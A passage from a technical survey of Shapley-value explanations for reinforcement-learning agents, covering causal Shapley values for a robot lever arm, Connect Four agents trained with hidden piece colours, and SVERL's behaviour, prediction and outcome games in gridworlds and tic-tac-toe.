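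An earlier version of the agent used 20 state features. Remman and Lekkas (2021), in *Robotic Lever Manipulation using Hindsight Experience Replay and Shapley Additive Explanations*, trained it for 1,500 episodes in a fast simulator and 300 in a more accurate one, then ran it on the real arm without further training. It usually succeeded, though it sometimes moved the lever too far and once gripped the lever's base. SHAP assigned surprisingly little importance to the joint angles, even though three of the four actions turn those joints. Remman and Lekkas suspected that the assumption of independent features caused this. The second study cut the state to eight features and replaced that assumption with a causal diagram.

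### Setting features by intervention

The method comes from Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*. To evaluate a coalition, one imagines setting the known features by hand and letting the unknown ones respond according to the diagram:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)\big] = \int f(x_C, X_{\bar C})\; P\big(X_{\bar C} \mid do(X_C = x_C)\big)\, dX_{\bar C}.$$

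Features downstream of the known ones change, while features upstream keep their usual distribution. Under conditional replacement, a known effect also changes the distribution of its causes, because it carries information about them. The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same, so all four axioms hold for this game.

The intervention also makes it possible to split each marginal contribution in two. Suppose feature $i$ joins coalition $C$, and let $D$ be the features that are still unknown. The *direct effect* is the change in output when $i$ takes its actual value and the features in $D$ do not respond:

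$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{C\cup\{i\}}, X_D) \mid do(x_C)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_C, X_{D\cup\{i\}}) \mid do(x_C)\big].$$

The *indirect effect* is the further change when they do respond:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{C\cup\{i\}}, X_D) \mid do(x_{C\cup\{i\}})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_{C\cup\{i\}}, X_D) \mid do(x_C)\big].$$

The direct and indirect effects add up to the marginal contribution. Averaging each effect over all orderings gives the direct and indirect parts of the Shapley value. Under marginal replacement, the indirect part is always zero.

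### A joint and a lever

Suppose a joint pushes the lever so that their angles are always equal, and the joint's motor is stiff enough that pressing on the lever doesn't turn the joint. Both angles average 0 over the robot's experience and are now 0.4. The policy reads only the lever's angle and outputs a motor command equal to it, so the Shapley values of the two angles add up to 0.4.

If the lever's angle is known, the command is 0.4 under every rule. If only the joint's angle is known, the average command is 0 under marginal replacement and 0.4 under conditional replacement. As with the arrow and the distance on the car's road signs, marginal replacement therefore gives all the credit to the feature the policy uses, here the lever's angle, while conditional replacement gives each feature 0.2. The causal rule also gives each feature 0.2, but here the reason is that turning the joint to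 0.4 pushes the lever to 0.4. The joint's credit is entirely indirect, because the policy never uses the joint's angle, and the lever's credit is entirely direct.

Causal and conditional values agree here only because the policy uses the effect (the lever's angle) and not the cause (the joint's angle). A second policy that uses only the joint's angle, and outputs that angle as its command, would behave identically on the real robot, so conditional replacement would again give each feature 0.2. The causal rule would give the joint all the credit, because setting the lever by hand doesn't turn the joint, and knowing only the lever's angle therefore gives a value of 0.

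| Rule | First policy (reads the lever) | Second policy (reads the joint) |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | joint 0, lever 0.4 | joint 0.4, lever 0 |
| Conditional | joint 0.2, lever 0.2 | joint 0.2, lever 0.2 |
| Causal | joint 0.2, lever 0.2 | joint 0.4, lever 0 |

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) proposes using causal knowledge in another way, by counting only the orderings in which causes come before their effects. This gives the joint all 0.4 under both policies, even the one that never reads it. Beechey and colleagues suggest the method as a possible extension of SVERL, but it does not satisfy the symmetry axiom and can be unstable. Heskes and colleagues show the instability with a function that equals 1 when exactly one of two independent binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input has a Shapley value of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second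 changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2 but does not change the causal values.

### Whether ordinary Shapley values are causal

Heskes and colleagues object that marginal values miss root causes because they include only direct effects. Their example is a model that predicts bike rentals in Washington, D.C. On an October day and a December day in 2012, the temperature was about 13 degrees, and the model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 rentals. Marginal values attributed both predictions almost entirely to the temperature. Causal values also attributed some of each prediction to the season, which distinguished a cool October day from a mild December one.

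The reply is the argument by Janzing and colleagues, described earlier, that marginal values are already causal with respect to the numbers fed into the algorithm. This argument requires no knowledge of how the real features affect one another. For the robot, the disagreement is about what "setting the joint's angle" means. It can mean sending the network a false reading, which leaves the lever where it is, or turning the joint itself, which moves the lever. Marginal values describe the effect of the false reading, which is what an engineer worried about a faulty sensor needs. Causal values describe the effect of turning the joint, which is what an engineer needs to learn how the arm's position affects the command.

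Conditional values are harder to defend as causal. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that for two features they equal the average of the asymmetric values for the two possible directions of the arrow. In the example, the joint gets 0.4 with one direction and 0 with the other, so its conditional value is 0.2. Rozenfeld concludes that conditional replacement treats correlation as causation and should be avoided. That follows only if one reads the shares as effects. Beechey and colleagues, who prefer conditional replacement, say that their values measure statistical contributions and do not reveal causal mechanisms.

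### What takes the place of the transition dynamics

Drawing a complete diagram is often too much to ask, so Heskes and colleagues require only a partial order. The user sorts the features into groups and puts the groups in causal order. For each group, the user also states whether its members are correlated because they influence one another or because they share a hidden cause. To draw one sample for a coalition:

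1. Go through the groups in causal order.
2. In each group, draw the unknown features from their distribution given the features in earlier groups, whether known or already drawn.
3. If the group's members influence one another, make the draw depend on the known members as well. If they share a hidden cause, ignore the known members.
4. After the last group, run the network on the completed state.

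The average output over many samples estimates $v(C)$. Remman and colleagues put the target angle first, then the three joint angles, then the gripper's opening and the two distances, and finally the lever's angle. They assumed no hidden causes. If only the lever's angle is known, its value goes into the network but does not affect how the other features are sampled, because they all come earlier in the order.

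The procedure needs the causal order and enough recorded states to estimate the distributions, but no state transitions or simulator. Estimating the distributions makes it more demanding than marginal replacement. Heskes and colleagues fitted a multivariate normal distribution, and Remman and colleagues adapted their code. A normal distribution can represent only linear relations, but the distance to the lever depends on sines and cosines of the joint angles, so samples can still pair joint angles with a distance that the arm can't have.

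Remman and colleagues call the method "causal SHAP", but *Causal SHAP* (2025) describes a different method, which weights each feature's contributions by its total causal effect on the target variable. In current software for the method described here, such as *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, the user supplies the same order and the same statements about hidden causes.

### How the attributions changed

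Remman and colleagues ran the trained agent on the real arm for 15 episodes. They explained three moments from two of these episodes, and the other 13 served as background data. For comparison they used KernelSHAP, the version of SHAP that fits a linear model. (The criticism by Beechey and colleagues that such studies assume independent features applies only to this half of the study.)

The contrast was clearest while the arm was pulling the lever. Under KernelSHAP, the two distances accounted for more than half of the total size of the Shapley values for the shoulder, elbow and gripper actions. The causal method attributed less to the distances and more to the joint angles. The same pattern appeared when the arm pushed the lever with its gripper closed and, with some exceptions, when it grasped the lever. One exception was the wrist's angle, which had a larger share in the wrist action under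 KernelSHAP than under the causal method.

Remman and colleagues consider the causal explanations closer to human intuition, since it is difficult to control a joint without knowing where it is. But the change follows largely from the order they supplied. The joint angles and the distances contain much of the same information about the arm's position, and the joints come first, so they receive credit for information the network gets from the distances. A joint can receive this credit even if the network doesn't use its angle, as with the first policy in the example, so the comparison doesn't show which features the network relies on.

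At the moment of grasping, the causal method gave the lever's angle the lowest share of the credit overall. Remman and colleagues call this "curious", because the agent needs to know where the lever is to grasp it. They think some of the lever's credit went to features earlier in the order.

### When the diagram is wrong

If the user of the two-feature example draws the arrow backwards, from the lever to the joint, the joint's causal share falls from 0.2 to 0 for the policy that reads the lever. The user cannot detect the mistake from the recorded states, because both diagrams are compatible with the same data. Sometimes neither direction is clearly right. *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Meng and colleagues, 2022) describes a car whose state includes both its distance from the start and its distance to the end, and whose policy reads only the distance to the end. The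 paper's method, which measures how much the action changes when a feature changes slightly, gave both distances the same peak importance, 0.502, because the diagram had an arrow from the distance from the start to the distance to the end. But both distances measure the same position, and with the arrow reversed, the distance from the start would get zero importance.

A hidden common cause has a similar effect. Suppose the joint doesn't push the lever, and the two readings agree only because changes in the supply voltage shift both sensors. Turning the joint would then not change the lever's reading, so the joint's share should be 0, but a diagram with an arrow from joint to lever gives it 0.2. The user can correct this by putting both features in one group and marking it as having a hidden cause, which makes the causal values equal to the marginal ones.

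No setting is right if both explanations are partly true. If turning the joint to 0.4 moves the lever's reading only to 0.2, and the voltage accounts for the rest of the correlation, the joint's correct share is 0.1. Assuming only an arrow gives the joint 0.2, and assuming only a hidden cause gives it 0. Heskes and colleagues acknowledge that even a complete diagram and unlimited observations do not always determine the effect of an intervention. One could measure the effect by turning the joint, but that requires access to the robot. Sarpong and Commey still list hidden causes among the open problems of feature attribution in 2026.

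The agent's earlier actions also create correlations. The shoulder, elbow and wrist have separate motors, so turning the shoulder by hand would not bend the elbow. The joint angles are correlated largely because the policy moves the joints together. This shared history is a hidden common cause, but Remman and colleagues' diagram treats the joints as influencing one another.

This may also explain the odd result at the moment of grasping. If the arm had not yet moved the lever, the joint angles could not have caused the lever's angle. The lever's angle would instead have influenced the joint angles, since the agent had moved its joints to reach the lever. But the method estimates a single relation between joints and lever from the whole dataset, which mixes moments when the arm is reaching for the lever with moments when it is moving the lever.

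Remman and colleagues regard the target angle as causally unconnected to the other features, and placed it first only because their software required a position for it. Its share was about the same under both methods, which they take as a sign that the algorithm had detected the lack of a causal connection. But the algorithm can only detect correlation, and the target was weakly correlated with the other features in the 13 episodes. Over time the target does affect them, because the agent moves the joints to bring the lever to it.

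Wang and colleagues point out that in a Markov decision process, one feature cannot affect another within the same time step. Every influence runs through the previous state and action. They still keep arrows within a time step, because changing one feature alone can produce an invalid state, but they also extend the diagram backwards in time. In a simplified game of blackjack, they used the extended diagram to measure how earlier actions affected the player's latest decision, and found that more recent actions mattered more. The added arrows represent the transition dynamics, and Wang and colleagues had to learn the corresponding functions from recorded episodes, so tracing influence through earlier actions requires at least part of an environment model.

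## Connect Four: training an agent to act with hidden features

An ordinary policy accepts only complete states, so marginal replacement and causal sampling both invent values for the unknown features. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) defines a coalition's value by conditional replacement for the same reason. Another solution is to train the agent to act when features are missing. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022) did this for Connect Four in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*.

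### Hiding the colour of a piece

In Connect Four, two players take turns dropping pieces into a grid of seven columns and six rows. The first to get four of their own in a line wins. Wäldchen and colleagues hide the colours of some pieces but always show which squares are occupied. The agent can therefore still tell which columns are full, and the hidden colours affect only how good its move is.

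The network receives three grids of zeros and ones, which mark the red pieces, the blue pieces and the open squares. To hide a piece's colour, the experimenters set its square to zero in the red and blue grids. The square is then zero in all three grids, which never happens on a fully visible board, so the input distinguishes a hidden colour from a visible one.

Each of the three agents learned by playing against itself. On each turn, the experimenters drew a fraction $p_h$ at random between 0 and a maximum, and hid the colours of that fraction of the pieces, rounded down. If $p_h$ was 0.3 and the board held 20 pieces, they hid the colours of six pieces chosen at random. The agent FI always saw every colour, while PI-50 had a maximum of 50% and PI-100 had a maximum of 100%.

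The agent learned with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which raises the probability of moves that turned out better than expected but limits how much each update can change the policy. The reward was 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss and −2 for an illegal move. The network outputs a probability for each column and an estimate of the return.

To measure how much this training weakened the agents' play, Wäldchen and colleagues matched them against Monte Carlo tree search, a program that simulates many games before each move. They also counted how many of the 41 moves in a perfectly played game each agent would have chosen.

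| Agent | Wins against 500 simulations | Wins against 1,000 | Wins against 2,000 | Perfect moves matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FI | 97.2% | 93.6% | 91.0% | 39 |
| PI-50 | 79.3% | 66.0% | 49.7% | 39 |
| PI-100 | 68.4% | 46.9% | 32.8% | 29 |

Training with hidden colours clearly weakened the agents, though none of the experimenters could beat PI-50. When the experimenters hid colours during play, FI fell towards the level of a random player. PI-50 declined more gradually, and even with every colour hidden it lasted longer against a perfect opponent than a random player did. PI-100 was the weakest of the three with full information, and its games against the perfect opponent became slightly longer as more colours were hidden.

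### Reading a coalition's value from the network

The players in the Shapley game are the colours of the pieces on the board. Let $a^*$ be the agent's most probable move on the full board $s$, and let $s^{(C)}$ be the same board with only the colours in coalition $C$ visible. The characteristic function is

$$v(C) = P\big(a^* \mid s^{(C)}\big),$$

the probability that the agent still plays that move. This gives behaviour explanations. Using the network's estimate of the return instead gives prediction explanations.

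Computing each value takes one run of the network and uses no background set, transition probabilities or impossible spliced states. The agent was trained and rewarded for its moves on partial boards, so its output on a partial board is a real decision, at least for the amounts of hidden information it trained with. The transition dynamics affect the result only through the games the agent played. Wäldchen and colleagues add that this makes explanations harder to manipulate. To hide a bias, someone would have to change the agent's behaviour on boards like those it trained on, and performance tests could reveal the change.

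An older retraining method obtains coalition values by training a separate model for each subset of features. *Feature Removal Is a Unifying Principle for Model Explanation Methods* (2020) points out that these models' predictions are not based on the original model. The method would also require more than a million networks for a board with 20 pieces, whereas hiding features at random requires only one.

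The trained values may not approximate conditional replacement. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that a model trained to predict a label can learn the conditional average if the choice of hidden features doesn't depend on the input. But a policy learns to earn rewards, and its best move when features are hidden may differ from the average of the moves it would make with full information.

Suppose the visible colours leave two boards equally likely. On one, column 1 wins and column 7 loses, and on the other, column 7 wins and column 1 loses. Column 4 has an expected reward of 0.5 on both. With full information, the agent always plays the winning column, so conditional replacement gives columns 1 and 7 a probability of 0.5 each and column 4 a probability of 0. An agent that has learned to play with hidden colours would choose column 4, because columns 1 and 7 each have an expected reward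 of 0. Its Shapley values describe how information changes the decision of a player who takes the hidden colours into account.

### Shapley values from the trained agent

PI-50 was trained with at most half of the colours hidden, so Wäldchen and colleagues estimated its Shapley values only from orderings in which at least half of the pieces come before the piece in question. These *partial Shapley values* satisfy linearity, symmetry and nullity but not efficiency. They drew about 26,500 orderings, aiming for an error of at most 0.01 with 99% probability. Their calculation assumes that the sampled quantities span a range of 1, but marginal contributions span a range of 2, so the error bound is about 0.02.

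The test of the Shapley values used 500 self-play boards on which the agent had at least 90% confidence in a winning move. The pieces that form a line of four with that move counted as the correct answer. Partial Shapley values generally ranked at least two of these pieces in the top three on at least 75% of the boards. Including coalitions with more than half of the colours hidden made the results worse, even for PI-100, which had trained on such coalitions.

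The reason was that PI-100's output became essentially random on many boards once more than half of the colours were hidden. With so little information, several moves may be about equally good, so the reward doesn't favour any one of them. PPO includes a small bonus for spreading probability over several moves, but Wäldchen and colleagues think it was too weak to make the output uniform. They suggest Q-learning as a remedy, because an estimated return has a sensible value even when the agent has almost no information.

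### The missing coalitions

Beechey and colleagues object that limiting the number of hidden features leaves out coalitions that the Shapley value needs, since a feature's importance may appear only when enough others are hidden. A made-up example with three pieces, A, B and C, shows how this can happen. Let the characteristic function be the probability that the agent blocks its opponent:

| Known colours | Probability of the block |
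|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| A, B or C alone | 0.7 |
| A and C, or B and C | 0.7 |
| A and B | 1 |
| all three | 1 |

Piece C adds nothing once A or B is revealed, but revealing C while both are hidden raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.7. C comes first in a third of orderings, so its Shapley value is 0.6/3 = 0.2. A and B get 0.35 each, and the three values add up to 0.9, as the efficiency property requires.

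If at most half of the three colours may be hidden, only one can be hidden at a time, so the only contributions left come from adding a piece to the other two. Averaging over the permitted orderings gives A and B 0.3 each and C 0, and the total falls to 0.6. A reader could conclude that the agent ignores C, although C alone would usually be enough to make the agent block.

Connect Four has a similar redundancy. Because the players alternate, the number of pieces of each colour is known. If the colour of only one piece is hidden, a player can work it out by counting the others, so a player who counts gains nothing from seeing it. Seeing a piece's colour provides new information only when the colours of other pieces are hidden too.

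The objection applies to PI-50 but not directly to PI-100, which was trained on all levels of hiding. But removing the limit is useful only if the additional values are reliable. Suppose the example agent has no clear preference when it sees no colours, and training happens to leave the probability of the block at 0.7 instead of 0.1. C's Shapley value then falls from 0.2 to 0, and A's and B's each fall from 0.35 to 0.15, although the agent's decisions with at least one visible colour are unchanged. The results on the winning boards suggest that unreliable values were the more serious problem in practice.

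### A tournament between explanation methods

An agent that can play with hidden colours also provides a way to compare explanation methods. Wäldchen and colleagues held a tournament in which each side had a masker, which saw the whole board, and a player, which saw only what the masker revealed. Each turn had three steps:

1. The masker applied an explanation method to the move PI-50 would most likely make on the full board, which gave each piece a score.
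2. It revealed the colours of the highest-scoring half of the pieces, rounded up.
3. PI-50 drew its actual move from its probabilities for this partial board.

Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win. The gradient method measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in each input, and SmoothGrad averages this over noisy copies of the board. GuidedBackprop, LRP and DeepTaylor work backwards through the network's layers, as DeepSHAP does, but under different rules. The Frank-Wolfe method, named after an optimization algorithm, searches for a small set of colours that keeps the probability of the move close to its value on the full board. For comparison, one side saw every colour and another saw a random half. Wäldchen and colleagues report these win rates:

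| Method | Against the full board | Against DeepSHAP | Against a random half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full board | – | 73.7% | 93.5% |
| Frank-Wolfe | 29.4% | 50.1% | 84.8% |
| DeepSHAP | 26.3% | – | 87.1% |
| GuidedBackprop | 25.4% | 50.2% | 86.1% |
| DeepTaylor | 22.6% | 43.3% | 80.5% |
| Gradient | 21.7% | 42.7% | 81.9% |
| LRP | 16.7% | 39.2% | 81.0% |
| SmoothGrad | 11.3% | 25.9% | 67.6% |
| Random half | 6.5% | 13.0% | – |

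DeepSHAP, GuidedBackprop and Frank-Wolfe practically tied when they played one another. It is impressive that the first two matched Frank-Wolfe, which directly searches for colours that preserve the agent's move. But these games did not include the Shapley values sampled from the trained agent. DeepSHAP's success doesn't show that it approximates those values, because it was much better than they were at finding the winning line.

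The tournament has a clear goal, and its players do not have to respond to invented colours. But a masker can help its player win without revealing the reasons for a move. In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022) illustrate this with pictures of boats and islands, in which sea and sky are equally common in both classes. If a selector shows only the sea for boats and only the sky for islands, a classifier can learn to identify the class from features that carry no information about it.

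PI-50 trained with randomly hidden colours, so it could not learn such a code with the maskers. A method can still exploit PI-50's existing responses, and Frank-Wolfe often chose pieces that suggested the right move for a reason other than the winning line. A high win rate therefore shows that the revealed colours are enough for good play, but it is weaker evidence of why the agent would make the same move on the full board.

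### What retraining requires

Training an agent with hidden features requires an environment where it can keep practising, as well as control over the training process. Both are easy to get for Connect Four, but a company that has bought a finished traffic controller may have neither. The agent must also still be able to act legally when features are hidden. In chess, the legal moves depend on the type and colour of the pieces, so the same scheme would not work without changes. Wäldchen and colleagues expect real-world tasks with many redundant features to be difficult, and recommend the approach mainly for evaluating other explanation methods.

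The agent must also be able to learn from partial observations. When colours are hidden, different boards can look identical, and PI-50 and PI-100 have no memory of colours they saw on earlier turns. Beechey and colleagues warn that training on partial observations may not converge. In Connect Four, it produced a capable agent with a limit of 50%. PI-100 played reasonably well on full boards, but its outputs were unreliable when few colours were visible.

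Even when training succeeds, the explanations apply only to the retrained agent. FI and PI-50 both matched 39 perfect moves, but against the strongest tree search FI won 91% of its games and PI-50 about half, so an explanation of PI-50 may not hold for FI. Beechey and colleagues point out that the mismatch can be worse if the original policy was poor or did not learn from rewards, because retraining then solves a different problem. Someone investigating a mistake made by an existing controller may find that the retrained one doesn't make it. Using the retrained agent in place of the original removes the mismatch, but the operator must then accept any loss of performance.

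Retraining may also be impractical for large systems. In *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, Hammersborg and Strümke (2023) cite an estimate that a chess network needs about 12 million games to reach acceptable accuracy. They therefore trained a copy to reproduce an existing network's move probabilities, alongside a second network that learned which pieces to hide from the copy. This needs fewer games, but the explanation applies to the copy, which usually becomes less accurate as more information is hidden. Beechey and Şimşek instead leave the agent unchanged and fit a separate masked network to its policy after training.

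## Gridworlds and tic-tac-toe: explaining actions, predicted returns and actual returns

SVERL leaves the agent unchanged and uses conditional replacement to calculate how its policy acts, on average, when some features are missing. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues tested it in environments small enough for exact calculation, including gridworlds of a few squares, tic-tac-toe and a simulated taxi. Their longer 2025 paper defines a separate characteristic function for each of behaviour, predictions and outcomes.

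### Three characteristic functions

In the behaviour game, the value of coalition $C$ in state $s$ is the average probability of action $a$ over the states that agree with the known features:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a).$$

The prediction game applies the same average to an estimate $\hat v^\pi$ of the return:

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s').$$

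The estimate can come from the agent or from an outside observer, and it need not be accurate.

The outcome game uses the return the agent obtains when it acts on partial information:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[G_t \mid S_t = s\big], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases} \tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s,\\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The altered policy $\mu$ lacks information only in $s$, so any change in return comes from the information missing there. If the agent comes back to $s$ later in the episode, it lacks the same information again.

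The behaviour and prediction games require the conditional steady-state distribution, but they don't require knowing where each action leads. In a small environment, counting how often the agent visits each state is enough to estimate this distribution.

The outcome game requires both the tally and the return under $\mu$, which depends on what happens after actions the agent may never take in $s$. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues obtained these returns by running episodes. In most of the 2025 examples, they used value iteration, which calculates returns from known transition probabilities. The returns could also be learned from stored data. With any of these methods, there are many returns to obtain. Beechey and Şimşek count a separate estimation problem for every pair of state and coalition, $2^n \times |S|$ in all.

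### The road signs worked through

Beechey and colleagues calculate all three games for the car that follows road signs, which spends half of its time at the first junction, (R, 10), and half at the second, (L, 2):

| Junction | Quantity | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Share of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (R, 10) | probability of turning right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
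| (R, 10) | actual return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| (R, 10) | predicted return | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
| (L, 2) | probability of turning left | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (L, 2) | actual return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| (L, 2) | predicted return | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

Either feature is enough to identify the junction, so each gets half the difference between "both known" and "neither".

At the first junction, the sign determines the turn but contributes nothing to the actual return, because both turns are equally good. At the second junction, where an uninformed car may drive off the map, the two features split the difference of 5.

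The predicted return is the return an observer would expect. Someone who doesn't know which junction the car has reached expects 8.5. Learning that the destination is 10 miles away lowers this to 8, so the distance gets a negative share, even though it does not reduce the return the car receives. The arrow gets the same share because on this route a right arrow appears only when the car is far from its destination.

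The equal division between direction and distance again depends on conditional replacement. If the car uses only the arrow, marginal replacement attributes all 5 units of the actual return at the second junction to direction.

### When knowing more lowers the return

The shares become unequal in Gridworld-B, where the features are the coordinates $x$ and $y$. The agent starts in square 1 or square 2 with equal probability. Square 2 is directly east of square 1, and squares 3 and 4 lead north from square 2 to the goal. Each action gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal adds 10. An agent that moves into a wall stays where it is. The best policy goes east from square 1 and north from the others. Under this policy, every episode passes through squares 2, 3 and 4 but only half include square 1, so square 1 accounts for 1/7 of the visits and each of the others for 2/7.

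Suppose the agent is in square 1 and knows neither coordinate. It goes north with probability 6/7 and east with probability 1/7. A wall blocks the way north, so the agent needs seven attempts on average to leave the square. It then needs three more moves to reach the goal, so its expected return is 10 − 7 − 3 = 0. If the agent knows $x$, it can identify the square, and its expected return rises to 6. If it knows only $y$, it could be in square 1 or 2, so it goes east with probability 1/3 and its expected return is 4. The Shapley values are 4 for $x$ and 2 for $y$.

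With an accurate table of action values, the altered policy's expected return can sometimes be calculated without running the policy, by weighting the value of each action by its new probability. This works for the car at the second junction, which it never visits twice in a trip, but fails in square 1. There, going north once and then acting normally gives a return of 5, and going east gives 6, so the weighted average is about 5.1. The correct value is 0, because the uninformed agent keeps walking into the wall.

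The best action in square 2 is north. The expected return is about 6.83 with neither coordinate, 7 with $x$ alone and 6.5 with $y$ alone. It is lowest with $y$ alone because $y$ makes square 1 more likely, and so makes the agent more likely to move east. The Shapley values are 0.33 for $x$ and −0.17 for $y$. The value for $y$ is negative because partial information, even when correct, can make the agent perform worse.

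A behaviour explanation of the best action does not always show how much each feature contributes to the return. In another grid, Gridworld-C, Beechey and colleagues found a square where $x$ contributed more than $y$ to the probability of the best action, yet the two contributed equally to the return. Knowing $x$ also made the worst action more likely.

### Why a value function cannot explain performance

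Explaining a value function with SHAP can differ from explaining the agent's performance, although studies that do this often seem to be about performance because a value function estimates the return. Gridworld-A is a simple example of the difference. It has two columns and three rows, with goals along the top, and north is the best action everywhere. The estimated return of going north is 8 from the bottom row and 9 from the middle row, and the agent visits these four squares equally often.

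In square 1, at the bottom, an observer who knows neither coordinate predicts 8.5. Learning $y$ lowers the prediction to 8 whether or not $x$ is known, so $y$ gets −0.5 and $x$ gets 0. Marginal replacement gives the same result. But an agent that couldn't see $y$ would still go north and earn 8, so both coordinates get 0 for behaviour and for actual return.

In tic-tac-toe, the agent plays X perfectly against a minimax opponent, which chooses its moves assuming the other side will reply as well as possible. A loss earns −1 and a draw earns 0. Every game ends in a draw, so the predicted return is 0 in every state the agent visits, and every square gets a prediction share of 0. In the position Beechey and colleagues examine, the opponent has two marks in a line and the agent loses unless it takes the bottom-centre square. In the outcome game, the opponent's two squares get the largest shares,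 because an agent that couldn't see them might not block.

In both cases, as with the traffic controllers' estimated returns, the estimate is for a policy that still sees every feature, so removing a feature from the calculation never changes how the agent acts. A feature can therefore get a large share when it has no effect on performance, or a share of zero when its effect is decisive. SHAP has the same problem, and more samples or a better replacement rule would not fix it.

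These examples are extreme, since few agents have a constant policy or a constant value function. Beechey and colleagues therefore also compared the two kinds of explanation on a random grid with 80 open squares, and found that they differed in every state.

Beechey and colleagues suggest that prediction explanations might help an agent choose what to change. In their dice game, an agent may re-roll either die, both or neither. After each action, the game ends with probability one half, with a reward of 1 if the dice total at least 10. The best policy keeps fives and sixes. For a roll of 3 and 6, the 3 has a share of −0.22 and the 6 a share of 0.23. In every state, a die has a negative share exactly when the best policy re-rolls it. This pattern does not hold in the middle row of Gridworld-A, where $y$ has a share of +0.5 but the best action still changes it.

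Farhadyar, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *EXPOSURE*, extend the prediction game to uncertainty, since a safe action and a gamble can have the same expected return. For a known part $o_C$ of the observation $O$ and an action $a$, they split the variance of the return $G$ in two:

$$\operatorname{Var}(G \mid o_C, a) = \operatorname{Var}\big(Q^\pi(O,a) \mid o_C\big) + \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid O,a) \mid o_C\big].$$

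The first term comes from the hidden features and disappears once all of them are visible. The second remains, for example because the opponent plays partly at random. A feature gets credit for reducing either kind of uncertainty.

Their agent acts on the full board, but its network also trains on boards with randomly hidden squares, so it can provide the coalition values itself. They compared its Shapley values with exact ones in tic-tac-toe and 4 × 4 Minesweeper, using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely. For expected return, the correlation was 0.67 against a random tic-tac-toe opponent, 0.67 against a nearly perfect one and 0.80 in Minesweeper. With a separate network fitted to an ordinary agent, it was 0.63, 0.49 and 0.66. The uncertainty shares still describe predictions, because the agent's later moves depend on the full board.

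### The least-squares argument

Both the behaviour game and the outcome game depend on how the agent acts when features are missing. Beechey and colleagues justify using the conditional average by asking which policy comes closest to the original when it can use only the features in $C$. Let $g(S_C,a)$ be the action probability under any such policy, and write $\bar\pi(S_C,a) = \mathbb{E}[\pi(S,a) \mid S_C]$ for the conditional average. Then

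$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(S,a) - g(S_C,a))^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\pi(S,a) - \bar\pi(S_C,a))^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar\pi(S_C,a) - g(S_C,a))^2\big].$$

The cross term is zero because deviations from the average cancel among states with the same known features. The first term on the right does not depend on $g$, and the second is zero only if $g$ equals the conditional average. The conditional average is therefore the closest imitation of the original policy, measured by mean squared error over the states the agent visits. The same argument applies to estimated returns, and it does not depend on how the agent learned or how well it performs.

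But a policy with similar action probabilities can have a very different return. At the second road sign, the closest imitation with no features drives off the map half the time. A driver who always turned left there would get a return of 9 without seeing either feature, and if missing features were handled that way, both features' Shapley values for the actual return would be 0 instead of 2.5. The outcome game measures how much a feature helps an agent that falls back on its average behaviour when features are missing. An agent that had learned to cope with missing features, like the retrained Connect Four players, might need the feature much less.

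### From single states to the whole task

Beechey and colleagues prove that, for behaviour and predictions, every feature's Shapley values average to zero over the states the agent visits, so this average can't show which features matter overall. The car example suggests why: each feature gets 0.25 for turning right at the first junction and −0.25 for turning right at the second.

Because $\tilde\pi_s^a(C)$ is a conditional average, averaging it over all visited states gives the agent's overall probability of action $a$, whichever features are in $C$. Adding a feature to the coalition therefore changes nothing on average, so each feature's contribution averages to zero. The paper attributes this result to the efficiency axiom, but that axiom only ensures that the features' combined contribution averages to zero.

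Marginal replacement has the same property if the background states are also the states being explained. Then the average contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition cancels its average contribution to the coalition of all the remaining features, so averaging signed SHAP values over an agent's experience gives no information about importance. Averaging their absolute values avoids the cancellation, but it can favour features that merely vary a lot, like the busy traffic detector.

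Outcome shares need not average to zero, because their baseline is a return from one particular state. For the car, each feature's share averages 1.25. In 2023, Beechey and colleagues also defined a global version, in which the agent lacks the features in every state and the shares are averaged over the steady-state distribution. For Gridworld-B, they report average shares of 1.43 for $x$ and 0.64 for $y$.

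These two numbers appear to be wrong. The definition gives $x$ shares of 4.5, 0.5, 0.17 and 0.08 in squares 1 to 4, and $y$ shares of 2, 0, 0.17 and 0.08. Weighting square 1 by 1/7 and the others by 2/7 gives averages of 0.86 for $x$ and 0.36 for $y$. Swapping the weights of squares 1 and 2 gives exactly the published figures. $x$ still matters more than twice as much as $y$, but the published amounts are too high.

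*BXRL* (2026), a proposal for explaining an agent's recurring patterns of behaviour, notes that both the local and the global version measure only how much a feature contributes to decisions. A feature that is central to the environment's dynamics can therefore get a value of zero, as the $y$ coordinate does in Gridworld-A even though it determines how far the agent is from the goal.

### The swapped taxi coordinates

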